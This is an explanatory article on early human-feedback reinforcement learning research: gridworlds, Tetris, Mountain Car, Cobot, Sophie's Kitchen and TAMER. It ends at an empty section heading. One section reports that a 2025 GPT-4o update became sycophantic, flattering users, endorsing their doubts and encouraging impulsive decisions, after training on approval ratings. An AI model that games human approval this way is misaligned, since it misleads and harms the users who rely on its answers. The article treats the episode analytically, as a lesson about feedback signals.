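# How toy domains shaped early human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning research

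## Learning from human feedback, and the small worlds used to study it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. A programmer usually writes the rule for giving reward, such as a point for every line cleared in Tetris. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person supplies some or all of the reward instead, perhaps by pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". Developers now train language models partly in this way. Most of the early experiments, from the 2000s to the late 2010s, used toy domains, which are simulated tasks kept simple so that researchers could run them quickly, control them and analyse them fully.

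### Reward, value and advantage in 25 cells

A gridworld is a toy domain in which an agent moves between the cells of a small grid. The interactive page *Gridworld* reproduces a widely used textbook example with five rows and five columns. The agent's state is the cell it occupies, and the 25 cells make up the state space, the set of all possible states. The agent has four actions: north, south, east and west. Most moves give a reward of 0, but trying to move off the edge gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it was. In one cell of the top row, any action earns 10 and moves the agent four cells down, to the bottom row. In another cell of the top row, any action earns 5 and moves the agent two cells down.

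The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A good policy earns a high return, which Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, define as the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, ranges from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the 10, walks four cells back up and takes it again collects 10 every five steps, for a return of 10 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4. Repeating the loop from the lesser cell collects 5 every three steps, for a return of about 18.5. An agent that starts on the lesser cell does best to take the 5 once, then walk to the better cell and loop there, for a return of about 19.4.

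With γ set to 0, this planning disappears. The agent learns myopically, considering only the next reward. Every move in the interior of the grid earns 0, so the grid's own rewards give the agent no reason to prefer one direction over another. A myopic agent will still find its way to the 10 if a person presses "good" whenever it steps closer, because the person has already looked ahead. Much of the early work on human feedback depends on that possibility.

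Three more quantities recur. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much higher the expected return is when the agent takes action a first than when it follows its policy from the start.

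Advantage depends on how good the agent already is. In the cell just below the 10-point cell, again with γ = 0.9, an agent that moves at random has a V of about 3.0 and a Q for moving north of about 7.9, so moving north has an advantage of +4.9. For an agent with the best policy, V and Q for moving north are both about 22.0, so the advantage is 0. Moving north is still a good choice, but it is no better than what the agent already does. Researchers went on to study whether people's praise behaves like Q or like A.

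An agent in this grid can store what it learns in a table with one entry for each state and action, or 25 × 4 = 100 numbers. Tables soon become impractical as worlds grow. A Tetris board of 10 by 20 cells allows up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns of filled and empty squares, and a car's speed is continuous, so its possible values can't all be listed. In such worlds the agent instead learns a function that computes a prediction from a few features of the state, such as the height of the tallest column. What the agent learns in one state then also changes its predictions for states it has never visited.

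This choice matters to a human teacher because, with a table, praise for one cell doesn't affect the next, so the person has to comment on each. With a function, one keypress affects many states at once, including some where the feedback is wrong. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) presented this generalization as an advantage of their method, TAMER, which learns to predict a person's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction. An earlier agent, which Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal trained in a virtual kitchen, had used a table.

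### What a person can tell an agent

Poole and Lee divide human input into advice and demonstrations. They count feedback, which conveys how good or bad the agent's behaviour is, as one type of advice. The experiments of this period require a slightly different division, into four types of input.

The simplest input is an evaluative signal. A trainer, a person who gives feedback live while watching an agent learn, presses a key for approval or disapproval, and the program records a positive or negative number called human reward. The second kind of input is a label that marks an action as right or wrong in that state. The trainer may press the same two keys in both cases, but the algorithm treats rewards as quantities to add up and labels as evidence about which action is correct.

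Comparisons depend less on the person's sense of scale. A rater looks at two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, so the rater need not be present while the agent acts. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the agent learns from the record. Knox and Stone pointed out in 2009 that people cannot demonstrate some tasks that they can still judge. A person who could never fly a simulated helicopter, for example, may be able to tell whether it is flying well. Knox and Stone also considered advice in ordinary language, such as "do this when that happens". They thought it powerful but out of reach for most people, since many advice-taking programs of the day needed the advice in a programming or scripting language. Language models have since removed most of that obstacle.

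Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) here means a particular way of training language models using comparisons. Raters compare pairs of answers a model has written to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

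### The testbeds and the software that spread them

Mountain Car is nearly as simple as a gridworld. A car sits in a valley between two steep hills and has to reach the top of one. It cannot drive straight there, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather momentum. The state is two numbers, position and velocity, and the three actions are to accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each time step until the car arrives. An agent that tries actions at random may go a long time without reaching the top. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, still single out Mountain Car among the simple control tasks as often hard to solve without deliberate exploration.

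In the usual research version of Tetris, one action is the final placement of one piece, and the score is the number of lines cleared. Knox and Stone chose Tetris and Mountain Car for contrast. Tetris has an enormous state space, but the agent took less than one action per second, slow enough for trainers to judge each placement separately. Mountain Car is a far smaller problem, but the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to single out an action.

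Atari games came later and are much larger. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turns each game for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into a reinforcement learning problem by adding an interface to an emulator of the console. The agent receives the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is normally the change in the game's score. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of real play.

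Bellemare and colleagues objected that researchers had designed most of the older testbeds, so the tasks reflected what researchers were already working on, and a method tuned on a handful of them might be good at little else. The team instead used commercial games, which had independent designers, tuning its agents on five and testing them on fifty more, chosen at random from a filtered list. One of its methods for describing the screen did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the others, a failure that a small set of researcher-designed tasks would hide. Not everyone followed this procedure. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that research groups evaluated their agents in quite different ways.

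Atari is a toy domain in that experiments on it need few resources, can be repeated and are under the experimenter's control, but it is much larger than a gridworld. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that searching exhaustively one second ahead, with 18 actions at each of 60 frames, would take about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps.

Shared software explains part of the popularity of these tasks. *RL-Glue* (Tanner and White, 2009) described a standard way for the agent, the task and the experiment to run as separate programs that exchange observations, actions and rewards, even if they are written in different programming languages. Tanner, White and Sutton (2009) trace the project back to RL-Interface, from 1996. RL-Library, a public collection of compatible tasks and agents, grew around RL-Glue, and Knox and Stone took both Tetris and Mountain Car from that collection. By 2009 someone was also connecting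 an Atari emulator to RL-Glue.

Because the parts were separated like this, putting a person in the loop took little work. The agent receives the reward as a number at each step, and its code runs the same way if a person types that number on a keyboard.

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) later served the same purpose. It put small classic tasks, Atari games, board games and simulated robots behind one interface, and gave a task a new version number whenever its behaviour changed, so that results stayed comparable. Gymnasium, its maintained successor, still includes Mountain Car and four text tasks small enough for tabular methods. Gym focused on episodic tasks, which end at a goal or a failure and then restart, rather than continuing tasks, in which reward accrues without end. This focus seldom causes problems when the reward is programmed, but it turned out to matter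 a good deal when people gave the reward.

### Why researchers chose small worlds

The trainer's time was the scarcest resource in these experiments. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reproduce the script for their Tetris volunteers, which allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real session. At less than one placement per second, a trainer could judge fewer than 900 placements in fifteen minutes. Programs that learned Tetris from the score alone could play hundreds or thousands of games. No volunteer would sit through that many, so researchers needed a task for which a few hundred judgements might be enough.

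The task also had to need little explanation. Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of each group could not program. Most people know what a bad Tetris move looks like. Mountain Car is less familiar, so trainers were told to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. Both tasks show everything relevant on the screen, so an attentive trainer can have an opinion about nearly everything the agent does. This raises coverage, the share of the situations an agent meets on which a person has given feedback. Coverage can be high even when the state space is enormous, provided that the agent meets only a small part of it while somebody watches.

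Researchers could also compute the best policy, at least in the smallest worlds. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, used a gridworld of 30 states, and their program recalculated the value of every state roughly 40 times for each move the agent made. The agent therefore acted almost optimally given the feedback it had and the discount factor they had set. If two agents with different discount factors behaved differently, the difference had to come from their objectives and not from how well they had learned. In larger tasks such as Tetris and Atari games, the cause is harder to identify, because an agent that does badly may have the wrong objective or may simply be a poor learner.

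Toy domains also made it easier to measure how well the teaching had worked, because they had built-in scores. In the 2009 experiments, the Tetris program counted lines and the Mountain Car program counted time steps. The agents ignored those scores and learned only from the trainers, and the researchers used the scores afterwards to evaluate the teaching. They also told the trainers which score to aim for and offered a prize to whoever trained the best Tetris player. Outside the laboratory, agents usually learn from a person because nobody has written down a score, and the person decides what counts as good. The experiments therefore show more about how well people can teach a goal they were given than about how well they can teach their own goals, which may be vague or change along the way.

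### Cobot, an agent with 254 trainers

One early project had almost none of these conveniences. LambdaMOO was a text-based online world, founded in 1990, where people met in virtual rooms to talk and play word games. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent of the same name that operated in the busiest public room, the Living Room, where five to twenty users were usually present. From May to October 2000, Cobot learned from these users by reinforcement. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, including raising a topic of conversation, introducing two users to each other, starting a "roll call" in which people join in to agree with a sentiment, and staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Virtual hugs and spanks also counted as reward and punishment, but carried less weight.

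Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so at most about one action in twenty received feedback. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", gave it 594 times. The researchers had expected a few enthusiasts to dominate, so they designed Cobot to learn each user's preferences separately and combine those of whoever was in the room.

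Success in reinforcement learning usually shows up as a rising average reward, but Cobot's average fell. Isbell and colleagues argue that this did not mean Cobot was failing. Users' tastes drifted, so a routine they enjoyed when it was new could later irritate them. Users whose preferences Cobot had learned well also tended to stop responding, since they saw no need to keep rewarding it for doing what they wanted. A falling average could therefore come from bored users or contented ones, and there was no hidden score in LambdaMOO to tell the two apart.

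So the team instead checked whether the policy Cobot learned for each user matched the pattern of that user's rewards. It did for User M, whose learned policy chose roll calls with probability 0.99, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls whenever User M came in. For most people the policy stayed close to random, because they had given too little feedback or had no strong preferences. This is decent evidence that the algorithm could learn from consistent feedback, but weaker evidence that anyone liked the result, since the team used the same rewards to train and evaluate the policy.

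Users also disagreed with one another, and some rewarded or punished Cobot for replies that were not part of the learning. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, report fewer than 700 training examples a month and say that replicating an experiment there was virtually impossible. Researchers could not, for example, repeat the summer of 2000 in the Living Room with a different discount factor.

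Something similar to the silence of satisfied users happened in Tetris, where most of Knox and Stone's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could make the agent play any better. If people go quiet in both a chat room and a puzzle game, the cause is probably a human habit rather than either setting. It is harder to explain why those Tetris agents learned so quickly. The algorithm might explain it, because it applied each judgement to boards it had never seen, or the reason might be that a person can take in the whole Tetris board at a glance and judge every piece soon after it lands. Researchers later argued over how far small testbeds mislead, and much of that argument is about whether a given result is due to people, the algorithm, or the size of the world.

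## Sophie's Kitchen: how untrained people use reward and punishment

Early systems that took rewards from people, including Cobot, mostly treated each reward as a judgement on what the agent had just done. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, at the MIT Media Lab, doubted that people would use rewards so narrowly and built a video game to test this. The player could use only reward and punishment to teach Sophie, a simulated robot cook, to bake a cake. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) describes the first experiment. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) reports several follow-ups that changed the algorithm to suit what the players had done.

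### The kitchen and the learner

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and baking tray all start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. She can hold only one object at a time. To bake a cake, she must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The possible combinations of places and contents give the kitchen around 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. One successful sequence that Thomaz lists takes 28 actions, many of them turns between the shelf and the table.

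The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of action values, Q(s,a), and corrects one entry after each action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state the action led to, and the "max" term is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α, which sets the size of each correction, was 0.3, and the discount factor γ was 0.75. Praise spreads backwards slowly, one step per visit. Suppose every entry starts at zero and a player sends +1 when Sophie picks up the bowl. The entry for that action rises to 0.3. The entry for the action before it stays at zero until Sophie takes that earlier action again in the same state, and then rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07.

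A γ of 0.75 also makes the agent fairly short-sighted. At the first of those 28 actions, a reward of 1 for the last one is worth 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004. The reward for finishing the cake therefore gave the agent very little guidance about what to do at the shelf, so it had to learn mostly from the player's messages along the way. The program added a penalty of 0.04 per step to discourage delay and a penalty of 1 for disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, which ended the attempt and sent Sophie back to the start.

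Players dragged the mouse up to make a green bar for reward, or down to make a red bar for punishment, on a scale from −1 to +1. Releasing the button sent the message. Sophie kept acting while they did this. Players could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object, and the researchers included the option only to learn what people were trying to say.

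Eighteen people took part. They had no training in this task, but on average they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7. Each played for as long as seemed necessary. The experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone and paid the player between $5 and $10 depending on the result. All but one succeeded, but MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* notes that the time it took depended heavily on the player's strategy. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people.

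### What players meant by a reward

The instructions described every message as feedback. Players using object clicks as feedback should have clicked on the object Sophie had just used, but for eight of the eighteen players, fewer than half of the object clicks were on that object. In interviews, many players said they had clicked on the object they wanted Sophie to use next.

Most players used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. When Sophie faced the shelf, fifteen of the eighteen players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray sitting on it. No useful step had just involved either object, so the reward could only mean "pick this up".

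Q-learning cannot represent such a message, so it credits the reward to Sophie's last action. If Sophie had just turned towards the shelf, this did little harm, because that was a sensible action. But if Sophie had just put the flour back unused when the player praised the bowl, the agent learned to put the flour back.

The interface may have encouraged some of this. The instructions compared clicking on an object to saying "this is what I'm talking about", which people also say when they point. So the experiment is good evidence that people will guide an agent if they have any way to point, but weaker evidence of how often trainers with only two keys try to do the same. The finding still influenced later designs. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER for a humanoid robot that accepts feedback on what the robot is about to do. People scold a child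 or a dog that is clearly about to do damage, and a robot that accepts this kind of feedback can learn from it before doing any damage.

Players also changed their habits over time. They sent 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, until many were responding to nearly every action. The researchers had expected the rate to fall as people got used to the game. In interviews, players said they sent more rewards once they realised this was helping. Several described Sophie as learning in "stages", which is quite accurate, since a reward's effects show up only when the agent returns to the same state, usually after a restart. Many also tried the object clicks early on but stopped when they noticed that these made no difference.

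This rise in feedback looks like the opposite of what happened in Tetris, where most trainers stopped giving feedback once they saw nothing left to improve. Perhaps people keep giving feedback while they think it changes something, and Sophie's players could see her getting closer to finishing the cake. The reported rise also covers only the first three quarters of each session, so feedback may have dropped at the end. Still, the timing didn't suit the algorithm, because Q-learning gains most from rewards given early, before the agent has explored for long.

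The third finding was that players gave more praise than punishment. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players were already sending more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial explanation, that players gave more praise because Sophie's cooking improved.

Thomaz and Breazeal offered two explanations in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an early write-up of the project. Players might have been treating Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and some said they thought positive feedback would work better. Or they might have given up on punishment because Sophie seemed to ignore it. A Q-learning agent that receives −1 just takes its next action, so the player sees no sign that it registered the punishment.

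A later experiment supports the first explanation. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article, reports that when players could reward Sophie herself, separately from the state of the kitchen, they gave about as much punishment as praise. Much of the surplus praise had apparently been encouragement. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, since a player can be both kind and discouraged by a lack of response. The surplus matters because steady praise can make an agent with a high γ keep going instead of finishing the task.

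### Changing the algorithm to fit the teacher

Thomaz's follow-ups handled each kind of message differently, and the biggest gains came from adding a guidance channel. Players could now right-click an object to put a yellow square around it, and the agent waited 1.5 seconds before each action to give them time to do so. If they marked an object, the agent chose at random among the actions that involved it. Otherwise, it chose by its Q-values as before. Players still left-clicked to give feedback on the last action, which updated the Q-values.

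Thomaz first trained twenty agents personally on a simplified cake-baking task, ten with guidance and ten without. Guidance cut the average number of actions from 151.5 to 92.6 and failed attempts from 4.4 to 2.3. Ordinary players benefited at least as much on most measures. Their agents needed an average of 816 actions without guidance and 368 with it. Attempts fell from 28.5 to 14.6, and failures from 18.9 to 11.8.

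Guidance gives the agent extra information at every step, so some improvement was expected. The number of different states the agents visited is perhaps more interesting: 124 without guidance and 63 with it. Both are around 1% of the kitchen's roughly 10,000 states. Coverage could therefore be high even when Sophie explored badly.

The second change, to how the agent handled punishment, followed from Thomaz's argument that "no" means both that the last action was wrong and that the learner should now correct it. Whenever a player sent a reward below −0.25, the agent updated its table as usual and then reversed its last action if it could, for instance by putting down an object it had picked up or by turning back. Using one object on another can't be undone, so in that case the agent carried on as normal.

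In data from 97 people playing online, undoing reduced the average number of failures from 6.9 to 4.4. The agents also reached their first success after 165 actions instead of 209. Training took 12% fewer actions overall, but that difference was not statistically significant. The online kitchen never offered more than five actions at once, so its figures aren't comparable with those from the laboratory.

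The third change was to let players see when the agent was unsure. Before acting, Sophie looked for a second at the object involved in each of the actions it rated about equally highly. A long series of glances therefore meant that the agent had no clear preference. Players who saw this gave 48% of their guidance at moments when Sophie had three or more options, compared with 36% for players who had guidance but no glances. The share they gave when there were three options or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (The two categories overlap at three, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

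Thomaz concluded that the glances helped people match their teaching to what the agent needed. That may well be right, but glancing at more options also took Sophie longer, which gave players more time to send guidance at those moments. In the comparison group, the wait was always the same. The extra time could explain some of the difference, and an experiment that held the waiting time constant would show whether it does. The result also concerns when people gave guidance, and doesn't establish that the glances made agents learn faster.

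### Does guidance help more in a larger world?

The kitchen experiments all used one small task, so they couldn't show how the benefits would change with task size. Suay and Chernova were among the few researchers of the period to test this directly, in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They used Thomaz and Breazeal's algorithm, with rewards and guidance, to train a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sort magnetic objects into two cups.

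They varied the state space by changing how the robot described an object. In the small version, the robot classed each object as either plain or patterned, giving 360 states. In the large version, it recorded four measurements from the camera image, such as smoothness and apparent area, giving 6,480 states. The task was the same in both, but in the large version the robot treated two plain magnets of different colours as different kinds of object and had to learn separately where each one went.

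Suay was the teacher in every trial and followed a fixed routine of commenting on each of the first 20 actions, then only after mistakes and during the five actions following each mistake. The pair ran three trials in each condition. The averages below come from Suay's thesis (2016), which gives the full results.

| Average, without → with guidance | 360 states | 6,480 states |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 18 → 14 (22% less) | 55 → 31 (44% less) |
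| Actions | 135 → 82 (39% fewer) | 367 → 201 (45% fewer) |
| Different states visited | 22 → 11 (48% fewer) | 69 → 43 (38% fewer) |

Suay and Chernova concluded that guidance helped more as the state space grew. The training times support this conclusion more strongly than the percentages in the thesis indicate, because the reduction for the small version is given as 28% but is 22% when calculated from the averages. The reduction in the number of actions differed only slightly between the two versions, and guidance reduced the number of states visited by a smaller proportion in the larger version.

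A gap of six percentage points is weak evidence when it comes from three trials per condition and one expert teacher. The large version also differed in more than size, since a small shift in an object's position could alter its measurements, and the robot spent longer trying random actions before settling down. The experiment reasonably indicates that guidance remains useful when a state space grows eighteenfold, but the claim that its advantage also grows rests mainly on the time measurements.

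The table also shows that the total number of states mattered little by itself. Without guidance, the robot visited about three times as many states in the large version as in the small one, and needed not quite three times as many actions. As in the kitchen, the teacher's work depended on which states the robot visited.

Suay's next study showed the limits of storing each lesson separately. Thirty-one people, most of them not experts, each spent ten minutes teaching the Nao to catch toy bugs crawling across a table, using three methods in turn. The camera image gave 76,800 possible positions for a bug, too many to cover one by one in ten minutes. For the method based on Thomaz and Breazeal's, the researchers merged these into 100, so that the robot would meet the same state more than once during a session. Participants got better results with another method, in which the robot asked for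 help when unsure and the teacher chose the action.

In both versions of the robot experiment, Suay's rewards without guidance added up to a negative total, partly because the routine called for comments mainly after mistakes. Still, the result shows that a teacher who only evaluates can give a badly performing learner a lot of punishment, whereas Sophie's players were doing more than evaluating.

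### Approval as a training signal in ChatGPT

The idea that approval expresses more than a judgement of the task became important in practice when companies began to train language models on approval. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate its answers. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

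In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

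This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs. The same update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The thumbs probably contributed, but how much is unclear.

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, like Sophie's green and red bars, combine several motives into a single number, and the training algorithm cannot separate them. Sophie's players praised mediocre cooking to be kind to the learner, whereas a ChatGPT user may press thumbs-up because a response was kind to them, which rewards the model for flattery.

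For the same reason, the 69.8% figure doesn't apply directly to chatbots. If users were equally generous in rating every answer, the ranking of answers would stay the same and training wouldn't favor flattery. Problems arise when users rate some answers more generously than others for reasons unrelated to quality, such as whether the answer agrees with them. The share of positive ratings wouldn't reveal this bias.

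The players also had a clearer job than ChatGPT users do. They knew they were teaching, they knew what a finished cake required, and they earned less if Sophie failed. They could see the effect of their messages and adjust, as they did when they abandoned the object clicks. A ChatGPT user is usually trying to get something done and may not know whether the answer is correct. Pressing the feedback button has no visible effect on the model, and the next version will also reflect the reactions of many other users. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time. A user who regrets a thumbs-up, for example after taking flattering advice, has little chance to correct its effect.

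After people had trained Sophie, the experimenter tested whether the robot could bake a cake, regardless of how much praise it had received. OpenAI tested its model's ability and safety before the release, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Its trial with a small number of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and stated preferences, so, much as with Cobot, users' approval was both a training signal and part of the evidence for releasing the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it.

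OpenAI later called that the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial users preferred the new version.

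## TAMER: learning Tetris and Mountain Car from praise and criticism

The agent in Sophie's Kitchen added a player's rewards to the kitchen's own and learned to earn a high total over time. By contrast, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that a trainer who presses "good" has already considered the action's later effects, so the agent only needs to learn what the trainer approves of and do that. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) presented an algorithm built on this idea. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.

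### How TAMER learns from a keypress

A TAMER agent learns a function, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts the human reward for taking action a in state s. In the early versions this was a weighted sum of features:

Ĥ(s,a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a number describing the state and the action, and each w is a weight that the agent adjusts as it learns.

When the trainer presses a key, the agent has to work out which action the person meant. In Mountain Car, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has already taken another action by the time the trainer responds. In 2009 Knox and Stone assumed a probability distribution for the trainer's delay and gave each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target. For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

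Suppose a trainer presses "good", worth +1, just as an action ends. The predictions in this example are invented, but the credits follow from the 0.2–0.6 second window.

| Action took place (seconds before keypress) | Time inside the window | Credit | Predicted reward | Credit × prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.30–0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
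| 0.45–0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 | −0.2 | −0.075 |
| Total | 0.40 | 1 | | 0.10 |

The agent predicted 0.10 and received 1, so its error is 0.90. It then changes each weight by the product of the error, the credit-weighted average of that weight's feature, and a small step size. If a feature was 1 during the two earliest actions and 0 during the others, its average is 0.75. With a step size of 0.01, its weight rises by 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.007. This raises the prediction slightly in every situation where the feature is present.

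This is supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples with known answers. It is usually easier than reinforcement learning. The agent learns nothing from silence, because a silent trainer may be either distracted or satisfied.

The agent computes Ĥ for each available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't deliberately try random actions. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the prediction for that action eventually drops below that of some alternative, and the agent tries the alternative. The trainer therefore directs the exploration, which works only if the trainer can recognise a better action when it comes up.

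TAMER can be built by modifying an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. On their supplementary website, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, which learns action values from a task's programmed reward. The main changes are to set the discount factor to 0, replace the task's reward with the keypress, skip the update when there is no keypress, and always choose the action with the highest prediction.

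### Tetris: a fast start and a low ceiling

In Tetris, the trainer judged each placement while the next piece fell, and the agent applied the whole reward to that placement, so it didn't have to divide credit. Five of the nine trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. The trainers practised before the run that counted and received some coaching. The instructions suggested, for example, punishing more and praising less until the agent did what they wanted, then praising it heavily.

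By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the score alone.

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | no learning yet | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | no learning yet | 586,103 | 3,000 |
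| Cross-entropy method | no learning yet | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The two highest-scoring algorithms searched directly for good sets of weights, trying many and building on the best. The genetic algorithm's peak score was nearly 9,000 times TAMER's. TAMER led early on, but one version of the relational learner came close, clearing about 42 lines in its third game. Its designers rejected that version because by the fifth game it had forgotten what it had learned.

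So human feedback made the agent perform much better early in training but far worse by the end. Good early performance is valuable for a robot that may break something each time it fails, but it matters much less in a simulation that can easily run thousands of games.

It isn't clear why the agents stopped improving. Some of the high-scoring programs also used a weighted sum of the same features, which shows that much better weights exist. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER's small, fixed-size updates could not find them. They also thought that a weighted sum might be good enough to choose placements but not to predict a person's reward accurately. The trainers may have contributed too, since most stopped giving feedback early.

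A later study suggests that people could teach Tetris to a higher standard, but not reliably. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had undergraduates train an agent with 46 features. After 720 placements, 47 of the 79 agents in one experiment cleared more than 100 lines a game, while 23 cleared one line or none. Only two cleared between 5 and 20, so an average would hide how divided the results were.

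TAMER wasn't responsible for all of those failures. To see whether misbehaviour would attract more attention, the researchers programmed the agent in one of the experiment's three groups to choose worse placements when feedback became less frequent. In another group, it did so on a schedule copied from another trainer's session. In the third group, where the agent always followed its best prediction, 16 of 19 trainers taught it to clear more than 10 lines consistently. Misbehaving agents learned less, and their trainers didn't give significantly more feedback. An increase appeared only when the researchers excluded the unsuccessful trainers, and even then the evidence was weak.

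Knox and colleagues also tested whether people need to know that they are teaching. They told 27 people that the agent was learning from them and 30 others that they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. Knowing that they were teaching may have mattered more to Sophie's players, many of whom had used rewards to encourage her or to point at the next object. Perhaps it mattered less in Tetris because each message concerned a finished placement that anyone could assess.

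### What made these tasks teachable

TAMER's success in Tetris depended heavily on its features. The 2008 agent represented the board with 22 numbers, including the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). Researchers had designed these features for earlier Tetris programs. TAMER represented each placement by how it changed these numbers, so when a trainer punished a placement that left a hole, the agent could learn to avoid leaving holes on later boards too. With only the board's 200 cells as input, it would have had to learn what a hole was from a few hundred keypresses of feedback.

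The agent also started with a routine that listed the legal placements and computed the board each would produce, so it never had to learn how to steer a falling piece.

A hole in Tetris causes trouble for many moves, but a person can see the mistake as soon as the piece lands. The game therefore also suits TAMER's assumption that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results or partly hidden behaviour for future work.

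Mountain Car was a harder test of that assumption, because the right move is sometimes to drive away from the goal. Each of the 19 trainers taught three agents, with up to 20 episodes per agent. The published results leave out each trainer's first agent as practice. The researchers compared the trained agents with two versions of Sarsa, which learned from the task's own reward using the same kind of features. They tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20.

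On average, the human-trained agents did better than the 3-episode version of Sarsa throughout. They also beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Agents taught by the best five trainers beat both versions, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

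Human feedback therefore still had an advantage in a faster task, but a much smaller one than in Tetris. The comparison leaves out some preparation on both sides. Tuning Sarsa took at least fifty rounds of adjustments, each requiring further trial runs, and the trainers had already driven the car themselves and trained a practice agent.

### Combining praise with the task's own reward

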